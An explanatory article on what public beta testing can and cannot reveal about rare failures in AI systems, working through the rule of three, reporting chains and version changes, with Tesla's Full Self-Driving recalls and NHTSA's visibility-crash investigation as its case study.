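# What rapid public beta expansion reveals and hides about AI system risk

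## Exposure, detection and the arithmetic of rare failures

A public beta is a release of unfinished software to ordinary users, whose use the developer expects to expose its faults. Developers of AI systems have released driver-assistance software and chatbots this way, among other products. Early release has technical as well as commercial benefits. Some failures are so rare that no private test of a practical size is likely to produce one, but a large group of users may encounter them within days. Whether the developer then learns of the failure is a separate question, as is what it can conclude when nothing seems to go wrong. Simple arithmetic helps answer both.

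Two other practices limit how far a faulty release can spread. In a canary release, the developer gives a change to a small share of users or machines first and compares them with the rest before releasing it more widely. A staged release widens access in steps, and each step should depend on the results of the last. A company might combine these methods by running a public beta, admitting people to it in stages, and sending every update first to a canary group of existing members.

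In all of these the developer learns about failures through exposure, meaning the amount of use in which a failure could occur. The unit varies with the product: miles for a car, sessions or queries for a chatbot, installations for a program on people's own machines. Exposure is a running total, which is easy to confuse with the number of users and even easier to confuse with how fast that number grows. Suppose two services have users who each start one session a day. One stays at 100,000 users and reaches 3 million sessions on day 30. The other starts with 10,000 users, doubles every week and reaches 3 million sessions on day 38, when it has 320,000 users and is five days away from having 640,000. At 3 million sessions, both services have had the same opportunity to encounter a rare failure. But a failure that appears at that point can do more harm in the second service before the developer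 responds, because it has more than three times as many users.

### The chance of meeting a failure once

Suppose that a failure has the same small probability p of occurring in every session. One session passes without it with probability 1 − p. If the sessions are independent of one another, n sessions all pass without it with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one failure is whatever remains:

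1 − (1 − p)^n

For small p this is very nearly 1 − e^(−pn), so the result depends only on pn, the expected number of failures. Suppose a failure occurs in one session in a million. A private test of 10,000 sessions has about a 1% chance of producing it. In a million sessions, the expected number of failures is one, but there is still a 37% chance of seeing none. Three million sessions raise the chance of seeing at least one to about 95%. The same calculation for other failure rates gives the following.

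| Failure rate | 10,000 sessions | 3 million sessions | 300 million sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1 million | 1% | 95% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.01% | 3% | 95% |

A failure is rare relative to a test if it happens so infrequently per use that the planned testing would probably not produce it. A failure that occurs once in a million sessions is unlikely to appear in a laboratory test of 10,000 sessions, but is almost certain to appear in a service that runs 300 million.

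### What a clean record proves

Developers more often face the reverse problem. They have watched n sessions without a failure and want to know how high the failure rate could still be. The usual method is to find the failure rate p at which a run of n sessions without a failure would be only 5% likely. Setting (1 − p)^n = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. Since ln(1 − p) ≈ −p when p is small, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. This result is called the rule of three, and it assumes that the sessions are independent.

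The rule is well known in medicine. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, addressed it to surgeons who were reporting operations with no deaths or complications, and advised using it for series of more than 30 patients. Aronson explains in *When I use a word . . . Medical powers of three* that if an adverse reaction does not appear among 100 people, its true rate may still be as high as 3%, and if it does not appear among 1,000, as high as 0.3%.

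The figure 3/n is an upper bound, not an estimate. The true rate may be far lower, and some statisticians think the bound is the wrong number to use in a decision. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that cautious upper bounds can backfire in later calculations, and recommends a full probability distribution that uses everything the analyst knows. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* adds that combining several such bounds compounds the pessimism. If ten components each ran n times without failure, their bounds add up to 30/n, even if all ten ran together as one system whose own clean record would justify a bound of 3/n.

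The objection is a good one where solid prior knowledge exists, but there may be little of it for a novel system, and then the alternative method does not help much. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) preferred the Bayesian approach, which starts from an observer's prior belief and updates it on the evidence. They showed that if an observer begins in a certain kind of complete ignorance and sees a system run for a time t₀ without failing, the observer should put the probability of its surviving a further time t at t₀/(t₀ + t). After 1,000 hours without failure, there is therefore an even chance of a failure within the next 1,000. To conclude from only 1,000 hours of testing that the median time to the next failure is a million hours, an observer essentially has to believe it before testing starts.

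*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 paper by Kalra and Paddock of the research organisation RAND, applied the same reasoning to driverless cars. It used the 2013 American road death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles as its benchmark. To show with 95% confidence that it does no worse, a driverless fleet would have to cover about 275 million miles without a death. The rule of three gives the same figure, 3 divided by 0.0000000109. A hundred cars running day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. By the time of the paper, Google's test fleet had covered about 1.3 million miles with no deaths. By the rule of three, that record excluded only death rates above roughly 230 per 100 million miles, more than 200 times the human rate.

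The figure of 275 million miles is a minimum because it assumes that no deaths occur during the test. With one death, the requirement would rise to about 435 million miles under Kalra and Paddock's binomial formula. Showing that a fleet is 20% safer than human drivers would take 11 billion miles, or about five centuries for the same hundred cars, if the test is to have an 80% chance of succeeding when the fleet really is that much safer. More common failures require far fewer miles. A fleet can show that it is no worse than human drivers by driving 3.9 million miles without a reported injury, for the injury rate, or 1.6 million without a reported crash, for the crash rate. A test fleet can therefore learn a fair amount about crashes before release but almost nothing about deaths.

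Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers cannot demonstrate safety through test driving alone, and recommended simulation, scenario tests and pilot studies as supplements. But their figures also explain the appeal of a public beta. A million customers who each drive 10,000 miles a year cover 275 million miles in ten days. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) acknowledges that nobody may be able to gauge the safety of these cars accurately until many of them are on the road. When customers supervise the software, as they do in driver assistance, their miles are evidence about the software and an attentive human together, whereas the 275 million miles were meant to test the software alone.

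### From occurrence to knowledge

So far, this section has counted a failure as seen once it happens, which greatly overstates detection unless the software records its own failures. Otherwise, someone has to notice the failure and report it, and then someone at the developer has to read the report and find the cause. A failure can be lost at any step in this reporting chain.

Suppose that a failure happens once a day. Users notice it 10% of the time and report half of the cases they notice, and the developer correctly traces 20% of the reports. The developer therefore gets a usable report for 1% of failures (0.10 × 0.50 × 0.20 = 0.01), or one every 100 days on average. By the rule of three, it would have to wait about 300 days to be 95% sure of getting at least one. The detection lag is the time from the first occurrence of a failure to the moment the developer recognises it. In this example,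 nearly all of the lag comes from failures that go unnoticed, unreported or untraced, rather than from the rarity of the failure.

The percentages are invented, but losses on this scale are plausible even for events that are hard to overlook. One study that Kalra and Paddock cite suggests that the official count of road crashes falls short by 60 percent.

If a fraction q of failures makes it through the whole chain, the earlier formula becomes 1 − (1 − pq)^n, which is the chance of at least one usable report in n sessions. With q at 1%, the 3 million sessions that gave a 95% chance of a one-in-a-million failure occurring give only a 3% chance of the developer finding out about it. Raising that chance to 95% would take 300 million sessions, during which users would meet the failure about 300 times. The rule-of-three bound also rises, from 3/n to 3/(qn), so 3 million sessions without a usable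 report rule out only failures more frequent than one in 10,000, rather than one in a million. A developer that has no estimate of q cannot state a bound, however many users it has.

Doubling the share of reports that engineers trace correctly halves the expected wait for a usable report. Doubling the number of users also halves the wait, but it does so by making the failure happen twice as often, which makes expansion a poor substitute for better reporting and tracing.

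The value of q also varies with the kind of failure. A driver will notice a car steering into a barrier, but a person who asks a chatbot a question because they do not know the answer is poorly equipped to notice a plausible wrong answer. For failures of the second kind, q may be close to zero, in which case the developer learns little even from very large exposure.

### Why more use keeps finding more faults

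Assuming a single failure with a single rate is a simplification, because large programs contain many faults, each with its own rate. The classic evidence on how those rates vary is a 1984 paper by Edward Adams, who studied the bug histories of IBM's mainframe operating systems. The rates spanned several orders of magnitude. Littlewood and Strigini report that, in his data, about a third of the faults caused errors only about once in every 5,000 years of execution. A small proportion of the faults caused most of the failures that users met, a finding that Fenton and Neil (1999) restate in *Software metrics*. Adams concluded that most of the benefit of fixing faults in advance comes from a relatively small number of high-rate faults, which turn up early in a product's life.

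A fault that causes an error once every 5,000 years of use will effectively never show up on a single machine. Across 5,000 machines in continuous use, it causes an error about once a year, and across a million machines, about 200 times a year, or once every other day. A third of the faults were of this kind, so users of a large installed base would run into many different ones.

Brady, Anderson and Ball, in *Murphy's law, the fitness of evolving species*, worked out what this spread implies for testing. By the formula above, a fault with rate E survives t random tests undetected with probability e^(−Et). If a program had only one fault, the chance that the next test fails would drop exponentially. With many faults of very different rates, testing finds the frequent ones first and the rare ones remain, so the chance falls only as k/t, where k is a constant for the program and the scope of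 the testing. If the developer removes each fault as it appears, faults disappear at the rate k/t, so about N₀ − k ln t remain after t tests, where N₀ is the number at the start.

The number of faults removed grows with the logarithm of the number of tests, so each tenfold increase in testing removes about the same number of faults, k ln 10, or about 2.3k. If k is 10, going from 1,000 tests to 10,000 removes about 23 faults. Going from 10,000 to 100,000 removes about 23 more, but takes ten times as many additional tests. The approximation holds only when tests far outnumber the initial faults but fall far short of the possible inputs, though Brady and colleagues argue that most real systems are in that range.

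This has some independent support. *Software reliability: Repetitive run experimentation and modeling* describes an experiment that ran software repeatedly on independently generated inputs. The failure rates of individual errors varied widely, and the logarithm of the overall failure rate was nearly linear in the number of errors corrected, as the k/t law predicts. Other data show slower improvement than the law predicts. Littlewood and Strigini tabulate the testing of a command and control system in which cumulative running time rose nearly twelvefold, from 6,380 to 74,364 units, while the estimated mean time to the next failure rose less than fourfold, from 289 to 1,054.

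A beta that turns up new faults after each expansion is not necessarily getting worse, since a sound program with an ordinary spread of faults would do the same. Similarly, a period with few new faults at one pool size is weak evidence that a pool ten times larger would find few. The faults found later can also be serious. Brady and colleagues point out that their equations apply equally to any consistently defined class of bugs, including those that could cost lives, as long as the program has more than a handful of them.

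### Where the assumptions fail

All of this arithmetic assumes that sessions are independent, that people use the beta as they will use the finished product, and that the system does not change. A public beta satisfies none of these conditions very well.

Independence fails because people do similar things at similar times. A hundred cars on the same road in the same fog bank encounter only one situation. If 3 million chatbot sessions consist of 30,000 distinct requests, each repeated a hundred times with trivial variations, the effective sample size for failures that depend on a request's content is nearer 30,000, and the rule-of-three bound is one in 10,000. Software is especially prone to this problem. Littlewood and Strigini observe that software failures come from specific, non-obvious combinations of events rather than from too much of an identifiable stress, so repeating a familiar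 combination adds very little evidence.

Early users may also differ from later ones. Suppose a chatbot fails once in every 10,000 sessions in a certain language and never in any other. If one beta session in a thousand is in that language, the overall failure rate is one in 10 million, and a beta of 3 million sessions has about a 26% chance of producing even one failure. If the developer then opens the service in a country where the language is common, and its share rises to one session in ten, the overall failure rate rises a hundredfold, though the software hasn't changed.

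Research on conventional software supports this. Littlewood and Strigini note that the reliability of the same operating system differs greatly between sites, and that no method existed for using results from one environment to predict reliability in another. Brady and colleagues go further, saying that a tester's measurements give virtually no information about performance in a customer's environment beyond what the program's initial quality and the scope and number of the tests already imply. In their own experience, a second tester who takes over "tested" software often finds important bugs quite quickly. Fenton and Neil describe two releases of a large commercial system in which almost all the faults found in pre-release testing were in modules that then showed almost no faults in operation. They suggest that uneven testing may explain this, but they had no data on testing effort to check.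 Use also changes over time. *Software Triggers as a Function of Time* (Chillarege and Bassin, 1995) followed a large operating system for two years after its release and found that the mix of conditions that triggered its faults changed.

The same problem affects comparisons with an outside benchmark. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 message to a system safety mailing list, objects to comparing a vehicle's record in low-risk conditions with an average that includes high-risk ones. A fleet that stays on dry roads in daylight could cover its 275 million miles without a death and still not be as safe as the human drivers behind the 1.09 figure, who also drove at night and on ice.

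### What a new version does to the evidence

The requirement hardest to meet in a public beta is that the system stay unchanged, because a beta is meant to find faults and fix them. Each fix produces a somewhat different system, and the clean record applies only to the old one. Littlewood (1996), in *Evaluation of Software Dependability*, says attempted repairs commonly introduce new faults. Linger, in *Cleanroom Software Engineering for Zero-Defect Software*, writes that the worst errors in traditional development usually came from fixes to other errors, and that some products reached a state where new errors appeared as fast as old ones were removed. Linger was promoting a rival method that eliminates most debugging, so this description may be somewhat harsh. Brady and colleagues cite a milder figure from Adams, equivalent to a net removal of 85 faults for every 100 repaired.

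How much evidence from earlier versions still applies after a change depends on how much of the system's behaviour the change could affect. Suppose a service runs 3 million sessions a week, releases a new version every week, and has seen no instance of some serious failure for a year. If all 156 million sessions from that year still count, the rule of three puts the failure rate below about one in 52 million. If only the current version's sessions count, the bound is one in a million. The appropriate bound lies somewhere between the two. Rewording a menu leaves nearly all the earlier evidence valid, but retraining a neural network can alter its behaviour on any input, so much less of that evidence can safely be counted.

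Littlewood and Strigini considered whether a long series of small improvements, each left in operation long enough to build its own record, might get round the problem. They thought it could work where the interactions between parts are simple and well understood, so that the effects of a change are predictable. They doubted it would work for complex software, because there is no upper limit to the damage a bad fix could do, and the only way they saw to gain confidence in a fix was to run the new version for a long time without the fix causing a failure. They also cited evidence that some large systems eventually reach a point where the next fix is as likely to reduce reliability as to improve it.

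Developers can recover part of the loss. Brady and colleagues note that many professional developers keep automated tests they can rerun after every change, and that these quickly expose new bugs in areas the tests already cover. When a failure first appears in public use, the developer can add a test for it and check every later version against it. No such test exists for failures nobody has encountered yet, so for those the new version has to build up exposure from scratch.

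## Tesla's driving beta, from a small group of testers to over a million users

Full Self-Driving (FSD) is Tesla software that steers, accelerates and brakes on city streets and highways to reach a destination the driver chooses. Despite its name, it is a driver-assistance system, so the driver has to watch the road throughout and take over when the software makes a mistake. Tesla sold it as "Beta" until 2024 and has since called it "(Supervised)". It has spread from several hundred cars to well over a million. US law requires Tesla to file a report on each safety recall, so there is a dated record of some of the faults found during this expansion and of how the company learned of them.

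### How the pool grew

Tesla released the beta to a "limited early access" group on 20 October 2020, according to the *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022). The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, publishes these reports, but the manufacturer writes them, so the chronologies in them are Tesla's own. Axios' *Tesla says "Full Self-Driving" software doesn't actually make cars autonomous* (2021) quotes a letter Tesla sent to California officials the following month, which listed what the software was "not capable of recognizing or responding" to, including road debris, emergency vehicles, construction zones and bad weather.

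According to a memo by the California DMV (2021), the state's motor vehicle department, Tesla reported that its pilot had 824 cars on 9 March 2021, of which 753 were employees' and 71 were outsiders'. Accounts of early 2021 often give a higher figure of 2,000 testers. Tesla planned to have about 1,600 cars in the pilot by the end of that week. The cars had driven a little over 153,000 miles, less than a tenth of the 1.6 million crash-free miles that Kalra and Paddock's benchmark for crashes required, and they had human drivers on hand throughout.

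According to the memo, further expansion would "need to be aligned with Elon Musk", Tesla's chief executive. Musk had just promised on Twitter to put a "Download Beta" button in cars within about ten days, citing "high levels of demand". In another post, which Jalopnik's *'Elon's Tweet Does Not Match Engineering Reality'* reproduces, he linked the button to the end of internal testing of a new build. Neither post made the expansion depend on what the existing testers had found.

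In September 2021, Tesla added a button that let drivers request to join the beta. The company first admitted those with the highest marks on a new Safety Score, and then the pool of testers grew very quickly.

| Date | Size | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| March 2021 | 824 | Cars in the pilot, mostly employees' |
| October 2021 | 11,704 | Cars running version 10.3 |
| January 2022 | 53,822 | Cars with FSD Beta |
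| February 2023 | 362,758 | Cars with FSD Beta installed or awaiting installation |
| March 2025 | 0.85 million | Active FSD subscriptions |
| September 2025 | 1.04 million | Active FSD subscriptions |
| June 2026 | 1.48 million | Active FSD subscriptions |
| September 2026 | 1.74 million | Active FSD subscriptions |

The figures for October 2021 to February 2023 come from recall reports, for which Tesla counted cars in its own records. They are more precise than the usual figure for early 2023, 400,000, which was Tesla's approximate count of owners with access, as reported in *Tesla's FSD Beta Now Active In 400,000 Cars In US And Canada* (Mihalascu, 2023). By then Tesla had opened the beta to nearly all buyers in the United States and Canada, a step that its *TSLA Q4 2022 Update* (2023) dates to the last quarter of 2022.

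The figures from 2025 onwards, which start with a filing by Tesla (2026), are harder to interpret. Tesla's *Q2 2026 Update* (2026) defines "active" subscriptions to include owners who paid once upfront and exclude free trials. Lambert (2026) notes in *Tesla FSD ‘subscriptions’ hit 1.74M, counted the way Musk’s pay package wants* that an upfront buyer stays in the count for as long as the car is active. The count therefore includes someone who bought FSD years ago and never switches it on, but excludes a new owner who uses it every day of a free first month.

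The pool grew fastest in percentage terms when it was small. It grew 4.6-fold in the three months to January 2022 and 6.7-fold in the next thirteen months, then took more than three and a half years to grow another 4.8-fold. In absolute terms, recent growth is faster. Tesla added about 260,000 subscriptions in the third quarter of 2026, compared with about 309,000 cars in the thirteen months from January 2022 to February 2023.

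Miles are a better measure of exposure. Customers had driven more than six billion miles on FSD by October 2025, according to Quartz's *Tesla’s record quarter comes with a cost*, and Electrek reports that the total reached 10 billion in 2026. Tesla reported 27.5 billion kilometres (about 17 billion miles) of "assisted driving" in a statement that Sina Auto (2026) reposted in November 2026, but this figure may include Tesla's simpler Autopilot system.

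Even six billion miles is 22 times the 275 million that Kalra and Paddock's benchmark for deaths required. But many versions of the software drove these miles, all under human supervision. Tesla's chart separates miles on version 12 and later from miles on earlier versions. In 2026 the company began sending older cars "v14 lite", which imitates the main version's driving on older cameras and computers. Very few of the miles were European. By July 2026 customers in the Netherlands, Lithuania, Estonia, Denmark and Belgium had driven 31 million miles, or about 0.3% of 10 billion, so a fault that depends on local signs or road layouts has had little chance to appear.

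### The braking fault in version 10.3

Late on Saturday 23 October 2021, Tesla released version 10.3 to its beta testers. The next morning, customers began to report false collision warnings and sudden automatic braking. The timeline comes from *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 21V-846* (2021), which Tesla submitted to NHTSA six days after the release.

Within hours, Tesla cancelled the update for cars that had not yet installed it. On affected cars it switched off the collision warnings and automatic emergency braking, returned the software to an earlier version, or did both. By Sunday evening its engineers had reliably reproduced the fault, found its cause and written a corrected release. They tested it overnight and began sending it out on Monday morning, turning the warnings and emergency braking back on in each car that installed it. On Tuesday Tesla decided to recall 11,704 cars. When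 it filed the recall report on Friday, all but 17 of them had the fix, and Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries.

Version 10.3 introduced an error that could break the connection between two chips in the car's computer. One of the chips goes into a low-power sleep when a parked car is in Sentry Mode, which watches for intruders, or in Summon Standby Mode, which keeps the car ready for its owner to summon it by phone. If the connection broke when that chip woke, the neural networks that process video on it ran less consistently than they should. When other vehicles were nearby, this could produce a negative velocity reading, as if one of them were moving backwards, which could trigger the emergency brakes.

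A fault like this is easy to find. It came up often because it needed only some traffic and a car that had been parked in a common mode. Drivers could hardly miss it, because the car braked by itself, sounded a chime and displayed a warning. Engineers could trace it quickly because the same sequence of events reliably produced it. Suppose it affected one drive in a hundred, testers made 5,000 drives that Sunday morning, and one affected driver in ten sent a report. Tesla would have had about five reports by lunchtime. If the fault had affected one drive in 100,000, it would have had only about a 5% chance of happening at all that morning.

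For the same reason, the episode is weak evidence that Tesla needed a large public pool. If the fault occurred in one of every hundred drives that began with the car waking from Sentry Mode and then met traffic, 300 such drives would give a 95% chance of producing it. A few dozen employees could complete that many in a week. Tesla's tests before release either left out this sequence or did not run it often enough, and customers produced it by parking and driving as usual.

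The quick response had a price too. Where Tesla disabled emergency braking, drivers lost a real safeguard until the corrected software arrived.

### Recalls over behaviour that testers already knew

The first beta release, in October 2020, included a function that Tesla called "rolling stop". It let a car go through an all-way stop, an intersection where every driver must halt, at up to 5.6 miles an hour. The function worked only if the driver had enabled it in the settings, every road into the intersection had a speed limit of 30 miles an hour or less, visibility was sufficient, and the software detected no relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby.

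Drivers had the function for fifteen months. Tesla met NHTSA on 10 and 19 January 2022 to discuss the function, and on 20 January decided to disable it, which affected 53,822 cars. The NHTSA report records no warranty claims, field reports or crashes related to it. Musk wrote on Twitter that "there were no safety issues" (Insurance Journal, 2022).

There was no detection lag in the usual sense, because Tesla had designed the rolling stops. Drivers had chosen the behaviour, so they had little reason to report it as a fault, and the beta could have run for years longer without a complaint. The absence of known crashes is some evidence in Tesla's favour. But the recall report does not say how many rolling stops the cars made, and without that number the rule of three cannot give an upper limit on the crash rate. The function was also only as safe as the software's detection of other road users,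 and a month after launch Tesla had told California that the software could not deal with "occlusions", meaning things hidden from view. More miles would not have settled whether a car should break a traffic law when the way looks clear, because that is partly a question of policy.

The February 2023 recall also began with the regulator. On 25 January, NHTSA told Tesla it had concerns about FSD Beta in four situations and asked for a recall. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-085* (2023), the concerns were about the car driving through certain intersections when the light had been yellow for some time, how long it paused at some stop signs, its speed where the limit changed, and its going straight on from turn-only lanes. After several meetings, Tesla agreed on 7 February to a voluntary recall of 362,758 cars "while not concurring with the agency's analysis". Fortune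 (2023) described the recall as the result of pressure from regulators and the most serious action yet against the company.

Drivers meet yellow lights and stop signs very often, and testers had been watching the software handle them for more than two years, but Tesla found only 18 warranty claims that might be related. The earliest dated from May 2019, 17 months before the beta existed, so it must have concerned something else. A warranty claim is an odd way to complain about a short pause at a stop sign, and Tesla may have had other signs of the behaviour. Some drivers probably saw it as normal driving, and others probably pressed a pedal and carried on.

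In October 2021 Tesla could return cars to a version without the braking fault, but a rollback would not have helped in 2023 because that recall covered every version of FSD Beta before the one with the remedy. Owners had to wait for new software. *Important Safety Recall*, the letter Tesla prepared for owners, identifies that software as release 2022.45.10 or later. The recall did not end NHTSA's concern about traffic lights. In October 2025 the agency had an open investigation into signal violations that covered about 3 million cars equipped with FSD, according to Quartz.

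### What an attentive driver hides

Tesla's 2023 report describes the danger as manoeuvres that could "increase the risk of a collision if the driver does not intervene". Such a crash requires both a dangerous mistake by the software and a driver who does not correct it in time. If the software made a dangerous mistake every 10,000 miles and drivers caught 999 out of 1,000, there would be one crash every 10 million miles on average. Over the pilot's first 153,000 miles, the same rates would produce about 15 dangerous mistakes and a 98.5% chance of no crash.

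If drivers caught only 99 out of 100 mistakes, there would be a crash every million miles, even though the software had not changed. If the software made a tenth as many mistakes but drivers became ten times more likely to miss them, the crash rate would stay the same. Drivers could plausibly become less attentive, because someone who has not had to intervene for months has less reason to keep watching. A low crash rate among alert early testers is therefore a poor guide to the rate among later users who have come to trust the system.

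Tesla could recover some of the missing information from driver interventions, but they are hard to interpret. Drivers take over because the car is about to hit something, but also because it is slow or in the wrong lane. Not Tesla App's *Update 2022.44.30.5 (FSD 10.69.25.1)* reproduces Tesla's instruction that driver-initiated disengagements "are expected from the driver". A log of the driver braking does not establish whether the car would have stopped without help, so engineers have to reconstruct what would probably have happened. If drivers take over early, there may be no mistake to record. Tesla had admitted that the 2020 software could not handle construction zones. If careful testers always switched it off before reaching one, the beta could accumulate millions of miles and almost no evidence about construction zones.

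People outside the company have even less information. *Tesla's Full Self-Driving Beta Testing* (2021), a letter to the head of California's DMV, describes videos in which it appeared that "collisions were avoided only because of swift action by the driver", though the writer could not vouch for the videos. That year NHTSA also wrote to Tesla about reports that testers had signed non-disclosure agreements limiting what they could share. If such agreements discouraged drivers from describing near misses in public, regulators lost one of their few ways to learn about them.

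Near misses still become known mainly when drivers publicise them. In *Tesla Full Self-Driving likes trains a bit too much*, Lambert (2026) describes a driver's August 2026 report that FSD version 14.3.7 had failed to stop at an active railway crossing and had nearly driven into a train. If accurate, one such account shows that the failure can happen, but not how often. Crashes in glare, fog or dust are a harder case because the driver may also see the hazard late.

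### Choosing careful testers

At first Tesla phoned each participant, according to the California DMV memo. That is feasible for 800 people but not for hundreds of thousands, and from September 2021 the company used the Safety Score to decide who could join first. In a later version of the score, described in Tesla's *Previous Safety Score Versions*, the car measured habits such as driving without a seat belt, and a formula turned them into a predicted number of collisions per million miles. The formula ignored all driving with FSD engaged and the five seconds after the driver switched it off.

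The five-second rule sensibly avoids penalizing drivers who brake hard to correct the software. But the exclusion also means that the score measures how people drive by hand, not how well they supervise FSD. Someone can brake gently and still be slow to notice that the software is about to run a red light.

Tesla did check drivers' attention after admitting them to the beta. By late 2022, a driver who ignored several warnings lost use of the system for the rest of the trip, and after five such "forced" disengagements Tesla suspended the driver's access for about two weeks. These penalties gave drivers a reason to stay alert and temporarily removed some of the least attentive from the beta.

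There is a good case for this kind of selection. New software is likely to have many frequent faults, and a small group will find those almost as well as a large one. If the group is careful, fewer of the faults will cause a crash before the developer fixes them. Version 10.3 fits this argument, since fewer than 12,000 cars exposed the fault within a morning and Tesla knew of no crashes. Tesla maintains in its recall reports that the driver is responsible whenever FSD is engaged, and that customers accept this before they first use it.

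Critics reply that a public road is not a test track, even when the testers are careful. NHTSA told Tesla that, despite the "beta" label, the software "is capable of and is being used on public roads", where it affects people who never agreed to take part. Selecting careful drivers also weakens the evidence. Suppose high-scoring drivers miss one in 1,000 of the software's dangerous mistakes and ordinary buyers miss one in 200. Replacing the first group with the second would raise the crash rate per mile fivefold. The pool of drivers grew 31-fold between October 2021 and February 2023. If the software stayed the same and each car covered the same distance as before, the two changes together would mean about 155 times as many crashes a month.

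The argument about selection applies much less to the present pool of drivers. Stumpf reports in *Tesla Says 75% Of New Car Buyers Subscribe To FSD* that more than 75% of new Tesla deliveries in North America in the third quarter of 2026 included FSD, and that every new car comes with a free month. Recent results therefore come from drivers much closer to Tesla's ordinary customers, although critics such as the vehicle-safety researcher Koopman, in *New Tesla FSD safety data*, reject the company's crash comparisons on other grounds. During the years when Tesla was lowering the Safety Score required for access, drivers with high and low scores used the same version of the software. Comparing their crash rates on similar roads would have given some idea of how far the early record depended on who was driving.

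## Tesla crashes in glare, fog and dust

FSD relies only on cameras to detect the road, and low sun, fog or airborne dust can blind them. Tesla designed a degradation detection system to detect poor camera visibility and alert the driver. NHTSA is investigating nine crashes in which that system appears to have failed, including one that killed a pedestrian. A missing alert is harder for drivers to notice than the braking fault in version 10.3, which they noticed within hours.

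### How the warning failed

In mid-2021, Tesla began switching its driver assistance from radar and cameras to cameras alone, and it sent the degradation detection system to new and existing cars in a software update. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the system either failed to detect common conditions that were impairing the cameras or alerted the driver only immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers to the agency revealed further similar crashes, and in each of those FSD had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

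A warning must come early enough for the driver to react. The software must recognise that something is obscuring its view, decide whether to keep driving, alert the driver and, if necessary, hand over control. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) asks Tesla how long each step takes. At 60 miles an hour, a car travels 264 feet during a three-second delay before the alert. The agency thinks drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that FSD was impaired, or that they were responsible for avoiding the hazard.

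Glare also makes it harder for the driver to catch the system's mistakes. If a driver corrects 999 of every 1,000 dangerous mistakes in clear weather but only 900 when facing a low sun, a dangerous mistake in glare is 100 times as likely to end in a crash. A good record of driver interventions in clear weather is therefore weak evidence that the car will be safe in fog.

Any detector of this kind must also trade missed warnings against false alarms. Suppose a car encounters 1,000 bright scenes that its cameras can handle and ten that they cannot. A sensitive setting might flag all ten dangerous scenes and 100 harmless ones, while a stricter setting might flag only six dangerous scenes and ten harmless ones. Drivers notice false alarms, especially if the car brakes, and can complain about them, but they rarely notice a missed warning unless something goes wrong. A public beta therefore produces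 far more evidence about false alarms than about missed warnings, and a developer that adjusts the detector just to reduce complaints could make missed warnings more common.

NHTSA has asked Tesla what it changed after April 2023 to reduce false detections and unnecessary braking in poor visibility, and what trade-offs it observed. The agency also asked why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. These questions are not findings, and Tesla may have had good reasons, such as drivers learning to ignore an alert that sounded too often.

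### From the fatal crash to an open investigation

NHTSA investigates possible defects in two stages, a preliminary evaluation and then, if its concerns persist, an engineering analysis. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) opened the preliminary evaluation, PE24031, because of four crashes. A 2026 NHTSA document with the same title opened the engineering analysis, EA26002.

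| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 28 November 2023 | Fatal crash |
| 27 June 2024 | Tesla submits its report of the crash to NHTSA |
| 28 June 2024 | Tesla begins work on an update to the detection system |
| 17 October 2024 | NHTSA opens PE24031, covering about 2.4 million cars |
| 18 March 2026 | NHTSA upgrades the case to EA26002, covering about 3.2 million cars |
| 2 July 2026 | NHTSA requests more information, due by 12 August |

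Tesla reported the fatal crash 212 days after it happened. The reporting deadline runs from the day a company learns of a crash, and NHTSA's documents do not give that date. Tesla may have heard about the crash late, discovered late that FSD had been on, or missed the deadline. If Tesla recognised the fault only when it began work on the update, it took at least seven months after the crash to do so.

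Tesla may have understood the underlying weakness much earlier. It built a degradation detection system in 2021, which suggests it didn't expect the cameras to work in all conditions. It also gave NHTSA an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us", which the agency considers relevant to what Tesla knew about the limits of a camera-only system. NHTSA has asked for the messages, tests and reports behind that document. Its date and contents may show whether the crashes revealed a new risk or confirmed one Tesla already knew about.

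NHTSA's tally lists mandatory crash reports or the media as the source for seven of the nine crashes, the manufacturer for two, and complaints to the agency for none. Hundreds of thousands of people had access to FSD, but a driver who brakes in time in a dust cloud may not know that the car should have given a warning, and so may not complain.

By early December 2026, NHTSA had not announced a recall or the end of the investigation. Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026) explains that an engineering analysis typically precedes a potential recall. The article covers a separate inquiry into a feature that lets owners move their cars remotely. NHTSA closed that inquiry after Tesla improved the software, because the incidents were infrequent and none involved a major crash. Tesla has also tried to fix the visibility problem with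 software, but the evidence for that remedy is much weaker.

### What the update and the crash records missed

According to Tesla's own analysis, its update to the detection system might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it at the time. Affecting a crash doesn't necessarily mean preventing it, so the update might have prevented fewer than three. The analysis gives no reason to think the update would have made a difference in the other six.

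Nine crashes are too few to estimate precisely what share of such crashes the update might affect. If they were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 7% to 70%. But the result is still a reason for caution about the usual argument for a public beta, that users expose a failure, the developer fixes it and everyone is safer afterward. In this case, a death prompted a fix that, at best, addressed a minority of the similar crashes NHTSA had identified.

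It is also unclear how many drivers have the fix. In March 2026, NHTSA did not know when Tesla had deployed the update or which cars had it. The agency is concerned about the detection system "both as originally deployed and later updated", and it listed six recent incidents that may be related. It has since asked Tesla which visibility updates each crashed car had installed, and crashes in updated cars would be direct evidence that the problem remains.

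On an earnings call in April 2025, Tesla described a "direct photon-counting" capability that it said eliminates degradation from glare. NHTSA has asked for the test results and a list of the cars that can use the capability. Even if the claim is right about glare, fog and dust can still physically block the view.

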